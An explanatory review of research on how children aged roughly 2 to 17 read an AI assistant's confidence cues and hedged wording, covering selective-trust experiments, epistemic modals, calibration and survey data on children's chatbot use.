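# How children and teenagers interpret an AI assistant's confidence and hedged answers

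## The problem and the concepts needed to follow it

AI assistants, such as the chatbot ChatGPT or the voice in a smart speaker, now answer many of the questions that children used to take to parents, teachers and books. Some of those answers are wrong. An assistant's wording, voice or display makes each answer seem more or less certain, and a young person has to decide how much weight to give that impression. Developmental psychologists studied how children make this decision about human speakers long before chatbots were common. Computer scientists are working on getting models to detect when they may be wrong.

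Suppose a seven-year-old shows an assistant a picture of a huge spotted animal with a wide, flat mouth and asks what it is. The assistant answers, "It's definitely a whale." The animal is a whale shark, which is a fish, and the child writes "whale" under the picture in a school project. Suppose the assistant had instead answered, "It might be a whale, but I'm not sure. Some very big sharks look like this." The guess is still wrong, but the answer now contains a hedge, meaning wording that marks a statement as less than certain. The hedge gives the child a reason to ask a teacher before writing anything down. Only experiments can show whether a seven-year-old would act on that reason.

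Eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online-safety group, gives more detail in *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). It reports that 81% of children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months, and that 53% of those users did so for schoolwork and 9% for company. Telecompaper's trade news item *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies the same 81% only to ages 11 to 17, so the age range is unclear. It also reports that 35% of child users use chatbots daily. In the United States, use rises from 36% of 9-year-olds to 73% of 13-year-olds, according to the Youth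 AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), even though the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 57% of US 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice.

So the typical request has an answer that can be plainly right or wrong. The psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman write in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) that by age 7, children often prefer a device to a person as a source of facts. They add that the devices give faulty information while "sounding confident".

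### From the model to the child

Four things need to be distinguished when a child asks an AI assistant a question for a school project. *Internal confidence* is a probability that a given answer is right, which engineers can obtain from the model. *Expressed confidence* is how sure the assistant seems from its wording, voice or display. *Perceived confidence* is how sure the child thinks the assistant is. The fourth is the child's response, which may be to believe the answer, check it, ask somebody else or ignore it.

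Any one of these can fail while the others work. The model may assign "whale" an unjustifiably high probability of 95%. Even if the assistant's wording conveys that number accurately and the child understands it and acts sensibly, the project will still contain the wrong word, and better phrasing can't fix that. Or the model may assign "whale" only 55%, but the assistant still says "definitely" because nothing ties its wording to the probability. The child then sees no sign of the model's uncertainty.

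Children can also misunderstand or disregard an accurate hedge. If an assistant is 55% confident and says "it might be a whale", a young child may hear only "whale" and think the assistant is sure. An older child may notice the doubt and be able to describe it to an adult, but still write "whale" because the project is due tomorrow and they have no other answer.

One failure can also hide another. A teenager who discounts everything a chatbot says will be right to doubt an overconfident wrong answer, but not because of anything about that answer. Each link in the chain therefore has to be measured separately. Evidence that a model's internal confidence is accurate doesn't show how children will respond to its answers. And when a psychologist finds that children believed a wrong answer, they still have to work out whether the fault lay in the model's internal confidence, the wording of the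 answer, how the children interpreted it, or how they acted on it.

### Calibration, accuracy and reliance

Calibration is the match between how sure an informant is, or sounds, and how often that informant is right. An informant is any person or machine that tells the child something. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes well-calibrated people as confident when they are informed or accurate and hesitant when they are not. If an AI assistant is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives as "70% sure" should be right. If only 40% are right, it is overconfident, and if all of them are, it is underconfident. A serious check needs hundreds of answers, because an assistant with a true 70% chance of being right on each would get exactly seven out of ten right only about 27% of the time.

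Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which is different from calibration. An assistant that gets 90 of 100 questions right and says "definitely" every time is accurate but overconfident. If it got only 60 right but rated its confidence in every answer at 60%, it would be much less accurate but perfectly calibrated.

That second assistant also shows why calibration alone isn't enough. It rates every answer at 60%, so the child can't tell the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. Suppose another assistant also gets 60 right but rates half its answers at 90% and half at 30%. If those ratings are well calibrated, 45 of the 50 confident answers are right, but only 15 of the 50 doubtful ones are. A child who double-checks only the doubtful answers will then examine 35 of the 40 mistakes. A blanket warning, the general notice that an assistant can make mistakes, has the same weakness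 as the flat 60% because, even if it is true, it applies equally to every answer.

A child can make two kinds of mistake with an assistant's answers. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. If an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, a child who believes every answer overrelies 20 times, while a child who has learned to believe none underrelies 80 times. Making children more sceptical of every answer is therefore a poor goal, and an experiment that reports only a drop in trust doesn't show whether the children ended up better or worse informed.

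Survey questions about trust have this problem. In Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 40% of teenage AI users said they would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one by a human, and 43% said they would trust it less. This doesn't show that the 40% are overreliant, because overreliance concerns particular wrong answers and the question wasn't about a particular article. Ofcom's remark that few children questioned the accuracy of AI tools is more relevant, because a child who never questions an answer can't be sorting good ones from bad.

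### How a selective trust experiment works

Much of what psychologists know about how children judge informants comes from one experimental design. It measures selective trust, which means believing some informants over others because of their confidence cues or their track record. Confidence cues are the words, tones, pauses, facial expressions or gestures that show how sure someone is. A track record is the right and wrong answers the child has already seen an informant give. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) describes a clear version of the design, used with 3- and 4-year-olds.

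The children watched films of two women sitting at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt. The first part, the history phase, gave each woman a track record. A man put four familiar objects in front of the women, one at a time, and asked each woman what the object was called. In one film, one woman named all four correctly. The other got all four wrong, calling a spoon a duck and a brush a plate, for example.

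The next objects were unfamiliar, such as a toilet flapper and a sprinkler attachment. In an ask trial, before each new clip, the experimenter showed the child a photograph of the object and asked which woman the child would like to ask about it. In the endorse trial that followed, the clip played, the women gave two different made-up names, such as "dax" and "wug", and the experimenter asked the child what the object was called. The names have to be invented because a child who already knew the answer would not need to rely on either speaker.

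The score is the share of trials, usually out of four, on which the child sides with the better informant. A child who guesses will average 50%, which is the chance level. In Pasquini and colleagues' study, when one woman had always been right and the other always wrong, 4-year-olds scored 88% on endorse trials and 3-year-olds 67%.

Experimenters have to rule out reasons other than accuracy for a child's preference for one speaker. Young children tend to favour speakers who share their accent or gender, according to *Development of strategic social information seeking*, a paper on how children choose whom to learn from. Pasquini and colleagues therefore used two women of similar age and looks, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt, and made the woman in pink the accurate one for half the children and the woman in yellow the accurate one for the other half.

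To study confidence, researchers keep this basic design and change what the informants do. In one of Birch and colleagues' experiments, two women said what was inside covered boxes. One said she knew it was a rabbit, while the other shrugged and guessed it was a puppy. On the later endorse trials both women spoke with equal confidence, so any preference had to come from what the children remembered. Other experiments skip the history phase and have one speaker sound sure and the other unsure during the test itself, which measures the immediate response to a confidence cue. Both designs report results as percentages, but those percentages measure different things.

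### What a score of 58% means

Scores near 58% recur in this literature. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014), preschoolers heard a confident speaker and a hesitant one, neither with a track record. They sided with the confident speaker on an average of 2.35 of 4 trials, or 58.8%. In another experiment by Birch and colleagues, 84 children aged 4 to 8 heard two equally confident women, only one of whom had looked inside the boxes. On 58% of later questions about new animals, the children chose the woman who had looked.

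Eighty-four children with four endorse trials each give about 336 answers. Guessing would favor the woman who had looked in about 168 of them, and the observed 58% is about 195. Guessing would produce a lean that large less than once in a hundred experiments, so the group as a whole was picking up on the difference between the women, although the lean was small.

The 58% is an average across the children, not the share of them who trusted the better informant. It could arise because every child leans slightly her way, or because 16% of the children choose her every time while the other 84% guess. These are very different situations for anyone designing an assistant, and the average doesn't show which one occurred.

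It is also weak evidence about a particular child. A child who guesses on four trials has a 31% chance of siding with the better informant three or four times. A child's result can also change on retesting. Juteau, Cossette and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences in Children's Preference to Learn From a Confident Informant*, gave 48 preschoolers the same confidence task twice, a week apart, and found only a moderate correlation between the two results. The correlation was small when 50 other preschoolers did two parallel versions with different speakers in one sitting.

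The task itself may partly explain a low score. Birch and colleagues also asked the children what was in the boxes when one woman had plainly looked inside and the other had not, and the score was again 58%. Afterwards, about a quarter of the children could not correctly recall who had seen inside. Lapses in attention and memory probably lower the score, along with any gaps in the children's understanding of confidence. The type of question also matters. In data from 374 children in *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, 7-year-olds endorsed the more accurate informant's answers on 59% of trials but chose to ask that informant on 80%. Someone who saw only the endorsement score would think these children had barely noticed the difference in accuracy.

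Researchers also disagree about what a child's choice reveals, even when the score is high. Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, point out that a child may avoid the woman who called a spoon a duck because she doesn't seem to be taking the game seriously, rather than because the child thinks she is ignorant. Some children ignore the speakers altogether. When asked why they had picked the invented word "reso" for an object, they said that it had reso-like things. In Guerrero and colleagues' own experiment, 7- and 10-year-olds chose between answers from their teacher and from the Internet, and most did not lose trust in a source after it gave an absurd word for the sound a dog makes. That was a single error on a written exercise, so it hardly overturns the results with preschoolers, but it suggests that selective trust depends a good deal on how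 the experiment is set up.

The forced choice is the most important limitation for assistants. A child who must pick one of two speakers may be drawn to one or avoiding the other, and Birch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which when children chose between a confident woman and a hesitant one. At home, there is usually only one chatbot. A child who sides with the more confident of two speakers 58% of the time might still believe everything the hesitant one says when no one else is there to choose.

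## Choosing a signal: which signs of uncertainty children understand at each age

An assistant can express doubt by saying "I think" or "it might be", pausing before it answers, raising its pitch at the end, or printing "55% sure" next to the answer. Children learn to understand these signals at quite different ages, so a four-year-old may miss a signal that a ten-year-old understands.

### Noticing a cue, understanding it and using it

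A signal of uncertainty works only if a child notices it, understands that it means the speaker is more likely to be wrong, and uses it when deciding what to believe or do. Noticing it only requires recognizing that one answer sounds different from another. Children seem to start using these signals before they understand them, following confident people before they expect confident people to be right.

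Fobert (2024), in *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues*, tested whether children expect a confident speaker to be right more often than a hesitant one. Eighty-four children aged 3 to 8 watched two women name pictures that the children couldn't see. One woman said things like "Oh I know, that's a dress!" with a raised finger, and the other said things like "Hmm, I guess that's a book" with a shrug. An experimenter then showed the children pictures with handwritten labels, some right and some wrong (a flower labelled "pen"), and asked which woman had written each. The 6- to 8-year-olds said the confident woman had written 66% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. For the 3- to 5-year-olds, the figures were 58% and 52%, neither reliably different from guessing.

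Yet children of about that age follow confidence. Twenty-six 4- and 5-year-olds in the same project saw the same videos, then learned names for new objects from the two women. One woman still sounded sure and the other unsure, and the children sided with the confident one on 73% of trials. Forgetting may explain part of the difference, because the labelling task required children to remember who had been confident. When the research group gave another 41 children aged 4 and 5 a session of similar length, 28 could still say who was who at the end. But a child can also prefer a confident person without thinking she knows more. Fobert points out that confidence may just make someone look important.

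*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* reports the opposite gap, between noticing a cue and using it. Preschoolers who had only confidence to go on leaned just slightly towards the confident speaker's answers, yet 77% picked her when asked afterwards which speaker was "smarter". That choice may reflect little more than a vague good impression, because the children had to name one of the two women. Fobert's children could answer "both" or "neither" to questions about who knew more, and the younger ones showed no preference.

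### "I know", "I think" and "I guess"

Most experiments on words use a hiding game. Two puppets disagree about where an object is, each with a different degree of certainty, and the child looks in one of the two places. In *Mental Terms and the Development of Certainty*, Moore, Bryant and Furrow (1989) ran the game with children aged 3 to 8. When one puppet said "I know" and the other said "I think", 3-year-olds chose at random. Four-year-olds followed "know" more often than chance, but far from always. Children did not reliably treat "think" as surer than "guess" until age 8.

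When an assistant uses "I know", "I think" and "I guess" to express different levels of confidence, adults understand three levels, but six-year-olds probably understand two and three-year-olds one. The classic experiments concentrated on English, as Matsui and Miura (2009) note, so these ages may not apply to languages that mark certainty differently.

Children's understanding of these verbs keeps developing through the later primary years. In *Developing organization of mental verbs*, 8-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults rated pairs of verbs by how similarly they used their minds for each. All the groups separated the verbs partly by how certain they sounded, and older children gave this more weight. In a second experiment, with 9- and 11-year-olds, children who were good at monitoring their own comprehension also gave certainty more weight. Participants rated words rather than deciding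 whom to believe, but the results suggest that an 8-year-old who knows that "guess" is weaker than "think" may not find the difference very important.

### "Must", "might", "maybe" and "probably"

An assistant can also express uncertainty without mentioning itself, as in "it might be a whale". Linguists call words such as "might", "may" and "must" epistemic modals when they express what is possible or necessary given the evidence. *The Acquisition of Epistemic Modality* (Ozturk and Papafragou, 2015) describes a 1982 experiment by Hirst and Weil in which two puppets disagreed about where a peanut was. Even young 3-year-olds chose a statement with "is" over one with "may" more often than chance, and older 3-year-olds chose "must" over "may".

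Noveck, Ho and Sera repeated the peanut game with 32 five-year-olds in *Children's understanding of epistemic modals* (1996). The children followed "is" over "might" on 84% of trials and "has to" over "might" on 71%. Half the children searched for the peanut and half only said where they would look, but both groups usually chose the stronger word. When the choice was between "is" and "has to", the score fell to 58%.

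Adults often use "must" as a mild hedge. An adult who hears "It must be a whale" understands that the speaker has worked out the answer and may not have direct evidence. Ozturk and Papafragou found much the same weakness as Noveck and colleagues. Their 4- and 5-year-olds distinguished "has to be" from a plain statement only 61% of the time, which is not reliably above chance. Hirst and Weil had reported more success, with 75% of 5-year-olds passing. On balance, a young child probably hears "it must be a whale" as a confident answer.

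Children learn the difference between "probably" and "maybe" at about the same age as the difference between "know" and "think". When Moore, Pure and Furrow used "probably" and "maybe" in a hiding game in 1990, 4-year-olds but not 3-year-olds searched where they were told the object "probably" was.

In the hiding game, the stronger word is always the right answer, so a child who likes strong words could get a perfect score without thinking about evidence. Noveck and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which one statement was true and the other false, and the true one was sometimes weaker. For example, if there has to be a parrot in the box, "there may be a parrot" is true but unhelpful, and "there has to be a bear" is false. Five-year-olds chose the true statements more often than chance but sometimes chose the strong false ones. Seven-year-olds routinely chose the true ones.

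Ozturk and Papafragou ran the best test of whether young children act on a hedge. Fourteen children with an average age of 4 years 10 months named foods or toys they loved and others they hated. They then saw pictures of twins, each with a box. One twin said that there was ice cream in her box, and the other said that there may be ice cream in hers. The child chose a box. When the item was one they loved, children should have picked the box with the plain statement, and they did so 86% of the time. When it was one they hated, such as cauliflower, they should have picked the "may" box, because it might not contain the item. They did so 61% of the time, still above chance. Adults chose correctly every time in both versions.

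A preference for strong words can't explain both results, so these children understood something about "may". Why cauliflower was harder is less clear. The researchers suggest that the "may" box could contain something even worse, and that some children preferred the nasty thing they knew about.

### When there is only one answer to judge

All of these games let the child compare two statements, which a lone chatbot does not. Ozturk and Papafragou's first experiment, with 48 children aged four and a half to six, is closer to using a chatbot at home. An animal hid in one of two boxes, and the experimenter made a single statement about where it was.

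While both boxes were closed, children should have disagreed with "the cow has to be in the yellow box", since the cow could equally be in the other one. They disagreed only 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Another group heard that the cow *may* be in the yellow box, and 86% of their responses were correct. But the correct response here was "yes", and children of this age tend to say yes to a reasonable guess. When the experimenter instead asked a question, whether the cow *can* be in the yellow box, correct answers dropped to 44%. This suggests that children's apparent success with "may" came partly from agreeing with whatever they heard.

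Children's difficulty with uncertainty goes beyond vocabulary. Ozturk and Papafragou cite a 2006 experiment by Robinson and colleagues that needed no modal words. An experimenter took a block from a bag and pushed it through a door of the same colour, and 5-year-olds had to place trays to catch it. If the bag held only black blocks, they put a tray under the black door. If it held both green and yellow blocks, they should have covered both doors, but they tended to cover only one. Psychologists call this premature closure, meaning that the child settles on one possibility before the evidence rules out the others. The ability to keep two possibilities open may not fully develop until age 9 or later.

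A five-year-old can understand that "it might be a whale" is weaker than "it's a whale" and still assume the animal is a whale, because no one has mentioned any other animal. For an assistant, this is a more serious obstacle than a child not knowing the word "might". The high scores in the two-puppet games therefore probably overstate how much a hedge on its own helps a child this young.

### Voice, face and gesture

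Children respond to how confident people look and sound well before they can tell "think" from "know". In *Sensitivity to Confidence Cues Increases during the Second Year of Life*, Brosseau-Liard and Poulin-Dubois (2014) had an experimenter show 70 toddlers, aged 18 or 24 months, how to use several objects while expressing confidence or uncertainty without words. By 24 months, toddlers copied a confident person more readily. Birch and colleagues also describe a preference for imitating confident-looking people at age 2.

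Toddlers notice hesitation in speech as well. In eye-tracking experiments, two-and-a-half-year-olds who hear "uh" before a noun look towards an object that is unfamiliar and new to the conversation. They have learned that people hesitate before difficult words. This is useful for learning vocabulary, but it falls well short of knowing that a speaker who says "uh" may be wrong.

*Intonation and gesture as bootstrapping devices in speaker uncertainty*, by Hübscher, Prieto and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of words, tone and gesture. The study asked 102 Catalan-speaking children aged 3 to 5 to detect a speaker's uncertainty. The speaker expressed doubt through words for some children and through intonation for others. Each child judged her from sound alone, picture alone, and both together. Children of all ages did better when they could see the speaker's gestures, and the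 younger group detected doubt more easily from intonation than from words. The researchers think tone and gesture help children work out what the words mean.

Children who are sensitive to signs of uncertainty early may still take a long time to read them as well as adults do. In *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, Krahmer and Swerts (2005) filmed Dutch adults and 7- and 8-year-olds answering quiz questions. Each speaker then rated how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The researchers picked clips of speakers who had been very sure or very unsure and showed them to 40 adults and 40 other children aged 7 and 8, who judged how certain each speaker was. The adults used a seven-point scale, and the children used a row of five faces running from sad to smiling. The researchers converted both scales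 to a range of 0 to 1.

| Speaker in the clip | Adult judges: sure / unsure speaker | Child judges: sure / unsure speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.79 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.47 |
| Child | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.70 / 0.53 |

Children rated the sure adults 0.19 higher than the unsure ones, while adult judges rated them 0.47 higher. The scale could explain some of this gap, since a child may well point to a smiling face because the speaker looked cheerful. Even so, the result suggests that second-graders miss much of the doubt that adults notice in an ordinary pause or a raised eyebrow. The exaggerated shrugs used in experiments with preschoolers are much easier to read.

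The same recordings show which cues went with real doubt. Adults rated their confidence at 0.75 on average when they delayed before answering, against 0.93 when they answered at once. Fillers such as "uh", a rising tone, eyebrow movements and odd faces also went with lower confidence. The child speakers also paused when they were unsure, but their "uh"s were hardly informative. Even in adults, "uh" did not always indicate doubt about an answer. Those who said it before admitting that they didn't know were more confident of recognising the answer than those who admitted it straight away, presumably because they felt close to remembering it. Anyone who scripts hesitations for a talking assistant would need to account for these differences.

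### What a typed answer loses

In most selective trust experiments, the hesitant speaker shows uncertainty through words, tone of voice, facial expression and gesture all at once. In the videos that Juteau and colleagues showed to preschoolers, the unsure woman said "Hmm, I think", shrugged, tilted her head, looked puzzled and spoke as if asking a question. Preschoolers' slight preference for confident speakers comes from experiments that combine signals like these. A typed chatbot answer can include "I think" but not the other signals, which the youngest children understand better. Typed hedges may not have even that slight effect on preschoolers.

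People often pause because they are searching their memory, but a chatbot's delay may come from a slow connection or a long answer. A child who has learned to read people's pauses as a sign of doubt could wrongly read a chatbot's delay the same way.

Reading the text aloud solves only part of this. If a smart speaker says "it might be a whale" in the same even tone as "it's a whale", only the words express doubt. The Catalan results suggest that a three-year-old would be more likely to go by the voice. A robot or animated character could also show uncertainty through its tone and face, provided the designer ties them to the model's internal confidence.

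Children may also trust information more when it is in print. Fobert describes work by Eyden and colleagues (2013) in which preschoolers trusted someone who had access to printed information and stopped trusting that person once the print was taken away. If children treat print as a source of knowledge, seeing an answer in writing may lead them to discount a "might" in it. This is a guess, because the preschoolers were judging a person who could consult print, not a hedge in the text.

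### Percentages and confidence bars

A display could avoid the problems of wording by showing confidence as a number or a bar, and some evidence suggests that children could use a simple scale. Leckey, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) report in *Toddlers' visual exploration during decisions predicts uncertainty monitoring 1 year later* that between ages 3 and 4, children become able to rate their own confidence on a scale in a way that tracks whether they are right. At first, this ability is unreliable. Children of two and a half and three and a half ask for help more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, but their confidence ratings can fail to separate the two. Krahmer and Swerts's second-graders could use a row of faces to rate somebody else's confidence.

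In the scale experiments, children point to a face to show how sure someone seems. The experiments don't test whether children can read a face, bar or percentage that an assistant displays and then doubt its answer. Percentages also require arithmetic, and children usually first learn them at school between about 9 and 12. A younger child may think "55% sure" is a good sign because 55 is a big number, or that a half-filled bar means the answer is still loading. Pictures of faces avoid the arithmetic, but children could mistake them for the assistant's mood. Designers should ask children what they think a display means before using it.

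### Signals by age

The experiments described here tested children up to age 11 and adults, but no teenagers. Since 7-year-olds already handle "might" and "has to" well, teenagers probably understand the common hedges, but whether they act on that understanding is still an open question.

The table shows whether children at each age can tell a signal of doubt from a more certain one. Percentages are shares of trials, and guessing would give 50%. A dash means the studies described above give no result for that age, although other research may exist.

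| Signal | Age 2 | Age 3 | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think" against "I know" | — | No | Yes, imperfectly | Yes | — | — |
| "I guess" against "I think" | — | No | No | From age 8 | Certainty matters more in ratings of verbs | — |
| "May" or "might" against "is" | — | Yes | Yes, 78–84% | — | — | — |
| "May" or "might" against "must" or "has to" | — | From late in the year | Yes, 66–71% | Mature at 7 | Mature at 9 | — |
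| "Must" or "has to" against "is" | — | — | Doubtful, 58–61% in two of three studies | — | — | — |
| "Maybe" against "probably" | — | No | Yes | — | — | — |
| Tone, face and gesture | Copy confident-looking people | Tone easier than words | Gesture helps | Partly, well below adults | — | — |
| Pauses and "um" | Notice "uh" before unfamiliar things | — | — | Partly, when they can also see the face | — | — |
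| A hedge in writing, with no voice | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| A percentage or confidence bar | — | — | — | — | — | — |

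## How children weigh confidence against a record of being right

A child who uses an AI assistant for a month will see it get some answers wrong. An adult would normally hold a mistake against the assistant more if it had said "definitely" than if it had said "I'm not sure", because the hedge gave some warning. If children reason the same way, an assistant that hedges at the right moments will gradually earn their trust. Experiments on this seem to contradict each other, with 5-year-olds appearing shrewd in some and gullible in others, but the tasks also demanded quite different things of the children.

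### Confident but wrong, or hesitant but right

The simplest test sets confidence against accuracy. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, 48 four- and five-year-olds watched two women talk about familiar animals. One woman got every fact wrong but spoke very confidently, saying for example that whales live in the ground. The other got every fact right but shrugged and said "I guess". Both then gave conflicting facts about unfamiliar animals, each in the same manner as before, and the children said whom they believed.

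Children who had seen the confident woman make mistakes sided with her on 40.5% of trials, compared with 58.8% for children who had seen no mistakes. The younger half, up to about 5 years 1 month, sided with her 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the older half did so 32% of the time. Forgetting doesn't explain the younger children's result, since the trend with age remained when the researchers left out children who couldn't say afterwards which woman had been right. The younger children may not have known that accuracy is the better guide, or they may have known it and still found the confident manner hard to resist.

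Fobert found something similar with 87 children aged 3 to 8. When accuracy and confidence conflicted, the children relied on accuracy to judge who was knowledgeable.

So by about age 5, a good record can outweigh a hesitant manner. But a preschooler could spot the mistakes in this experiment at once, while a child who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar animal usually can't tell that the answer is wrong. The experiment also didn't test calibration, because both women were badly calibrated. One was sure when she was wrong, and the other was unsure when she was right. A child could do well by remembering who had been right and ignoring confidence.

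### Two witnesses who make the same number of mistakes

To test whether children care about calibration itself, researchers have to compare two people who are equally accurate and differ only in how sure they are when they are wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2011) did this with adults and with children aged 5 and 6 in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*.

In a study by Birch and colleagues, participants heard a story in which two witnesses saw someone hit a ball through a window. One said she knew that it was sunny, that the ball was red and that Tyler had hit it. The other was just as sure that it was sunny and that Kenny had hit the ball, but said she only thought that maybe the ball was blue. At this point, both children and adults tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything.

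The participants then learned that it had been sunny but the ball was white. Each witness had been right once and wrong once, but only one had been sure about the answer she got wrong. The adults switched to the witness who had hedged, while the children stayed with the one who had sounded sure throughout. The children did much the same in a version about learning new words.

Adults lost this advantage when they had to do a second task while judging the witnesses. Like the children, they then preferred whoever had been most confident overall. Using calibration takes effort because the listener has to remember what each witness said and how confidently, then compare that with a fact learned later. A teenager who understands calibration might therefore fail to use it while rushing through homework with a video playing. That is a guess, since the experiments didn't include teenagers.

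The children may also have failed because this task was hard. The witnesses differed in confidence on just one statement, and the children learned the truth only after they had formed an opinion. To change their minds, they had to reinterpret something they had already heard.

### Covered boxes

Birch and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid both difficulties. The women made claims about four covered boxes instead of one ball, and the children could see whether each woman had looked inside before she spoke. A child could therefore tell when a woman was sure of something she couldn't know, even before learning what was in the boxes.

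In the first experiment, 502 children aged 3 to 12 saw a confident woman and a hesitant one. For about half the children, both women had looked in the boxes, so the confident one had good reason to be sure. For the rest, neither had looked, and the experimenter told these children that both women had got the answer wrong. In pilot tests without this step, children had invented excuses for the confident woman, such as "She must have peeked inside before." Afterwards, both women named new animals with equal confidence, and the children chose whose answers to accept and whom to ask.

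The table gives the share of these later choices that went to the woman who had been confident about the boxes.

| Age | Both women had looked | Neither woman had looked |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 53% | 51% |
| 5–6 | 57% | 48% |
| 7–12 | 55% | 51% |

The nine-point difference among 5- and 6-year-olds is statistically reliable. The four-point difference among the oldest children passes only a lenient one-sided test, and the youngest children showed no reliable difference. Birch and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a slight preference for the hesitant woman when neither had looked. Because the averages in that column are all within two points of 50%, it is safer to say that children stopped favoring unjustified confidence than that they came to prefer justified hesitancy.

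The children also preferred one of the two actresses, which the study had not planned for. Which actress it was changed the odds of a choice by about 31%, while whether the women had looked changed them by about 20%. Designers might consider this when choosing an assistant's voice or character, since a likeable one could easily matter more than well-judged wording.

Differences were larger when the experimenter asked which woman was smarter. About 72% of the children named the confident woman when both had looked, and about 54% when neither had. The gap appeared at around 4.8 years and grew with age, as older children increasingly judged the hesitant woman smarter when neither had looked.

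The first experiment could not show whether children were avoiding the overconfident woman or rewarding the hesitant one, but the remaining two separated these possibilities. In the second, both women were confident but only one had looked. On 58% of trials, the 84 children, aged 4 to 8, later sided with the woman who had looked, and 73% of the children called her smarter. Even the 4-year-olds alone did better than guessing.

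In the third, both women were hesitant and again only one had looked. A listener who understands calibration should now prefer the woman who *hadn't* looked, because she had a reason to be unsure. The 76 children, aged 5 to 8, chose her on 47% of ask trials and 48% of endorse trials. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, and the 7- and 8-year-olds did no better than the younger ones. Only about four in ten children called her smarter. Most children (87%) could say who had looked, so poor memory doesn't explain the results.

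An experiment can fail to find a preference because it is too small. Here, though, the 95% confidence interval for ask trials runs from roughly 42% to 53%, so a preference as strong as the 58% in the second experiment is unlikely. Children may also have shown no preference because the woman's hesitation after looking into the box seemed reasonable, since she could have seen a blurred or unfamiliar picture. Birch and colleagues think this is unlikely to account for the result, but they urge caution and call for other methods.

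They also describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Huh and colleagues about which shop had the best ice cream. Preschoolers believed a confident speaker over a cautious one when both were well informed, but showed no preference when both were only partly informed.

This helps to explain the apparent contradictions. Four- and five-year-olds can turn against a confident person whose ignorance is obvious, and 5-year-olds can prefer an accurate person who mumbles. Children can do either without thinking that doubt was the right response, and without reinterpreting an earlier claim, which Tenney and colleagues' story required.

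Children in Birch and colleagues' study could watch a woman open a box, but a child usually can't tell whether a chatbot has consulted anything before it says "definitely". If the answer is wrong, the child must discover the mistake later and remember how sure the answer sounded, which is closer to the task that 5- and 6-year-olds failed.

### Whether earlier hesitation sticks to the speaker

Children may also treat a speaker's confidence as information only about the answer being given. *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* (Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 51 four- and five-year-olds. One woman named familiar objects confidently and another named them hesitantly. Both then named unfamiliar objects, but for half the children the confident woman was now hesitant and the hesitant woman was now confident.

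The swap made almost no difference. Children sided with whoever sounded confident at the time on an average of 3.55 of 5 trials after a swap, compared with 3.75 without one. On the first trial after a swap, 81% of them followed the woman who had just been hesitant.

A preschooler who hears an AI assistant hedge about whales probably won't conclude that it is ignorant about volcanoes. But a child who doesn't carry earlier doubt forward is also unlikely to come to trust the assistant's "definitely" because it says "maybe" at other times. The children in this experiment never learned who was right, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do after seeing mistakes.

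### One informant and a music machine

In a different line of research, children hear a claim from a single informant and then see physical evidence that contradicts the claim. Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2016) developed the task for 4-year-olds in *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) extended it to 3-year-olds and adults in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*.

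A woman introduces a machine that plays music when certain blocks touch it. She recommends one of two blocks, saying either that she really knows which is better or that she has no idea and is just guessing. After she leaves, a second experimenter tries both blocks. In the clear-cut version, the recommended block fails all six times and the other works all six times. The woman then returns with two new blocks and says she knows which is better. The experiment tests whether her earlier "I know" or "I'm guessing" affects how much people trust her now.

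Among 296 adults who were given a new recommendation by someone who had made a mistake, the odds of following it after clear-cut evidence were about a third as high if she had been sure of her mistake as if she had guessed. There was no clear difference in a messier version, where the block she recommended worked on two of six tries and the other on two of three. That is reasonable, because a knowledgeable person might have been unlucky.

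The 118 three-year-olds behaved very differently. Before they saw the blocks tested, they chose the recommended block 85% of the time, with no clear difference between the woman who knew and the one who was guessing. After the test, they followed her only about 19% of the time, relying on what they had seen instead. But when she returned with new blocks, they still trusted her and followed her about 80% of the time, even though they had seen that her earlier advice was wrong.

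Four-year-olds in the study by Bridgers and colleagues trusted the woman less after her recommendation failed, but they didn't reliably lose more trust when she had been confident than when she had said she was guessing. If children judged an assistant the same way, a visible error would lower their trust in it, and hedging beforehand wouldn't reliably reduce that loss.

### A model of the listener

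Gelpí and colleagues used a mathematical model to check what each age group was tracking. In the model, an informant has two hidden traits. *General knowledge* is whether she tends to know about things like these blocks. *Self-knowledge* is whether she can tell when she does and doesn't know something, the ability that makes a person well calibrated.

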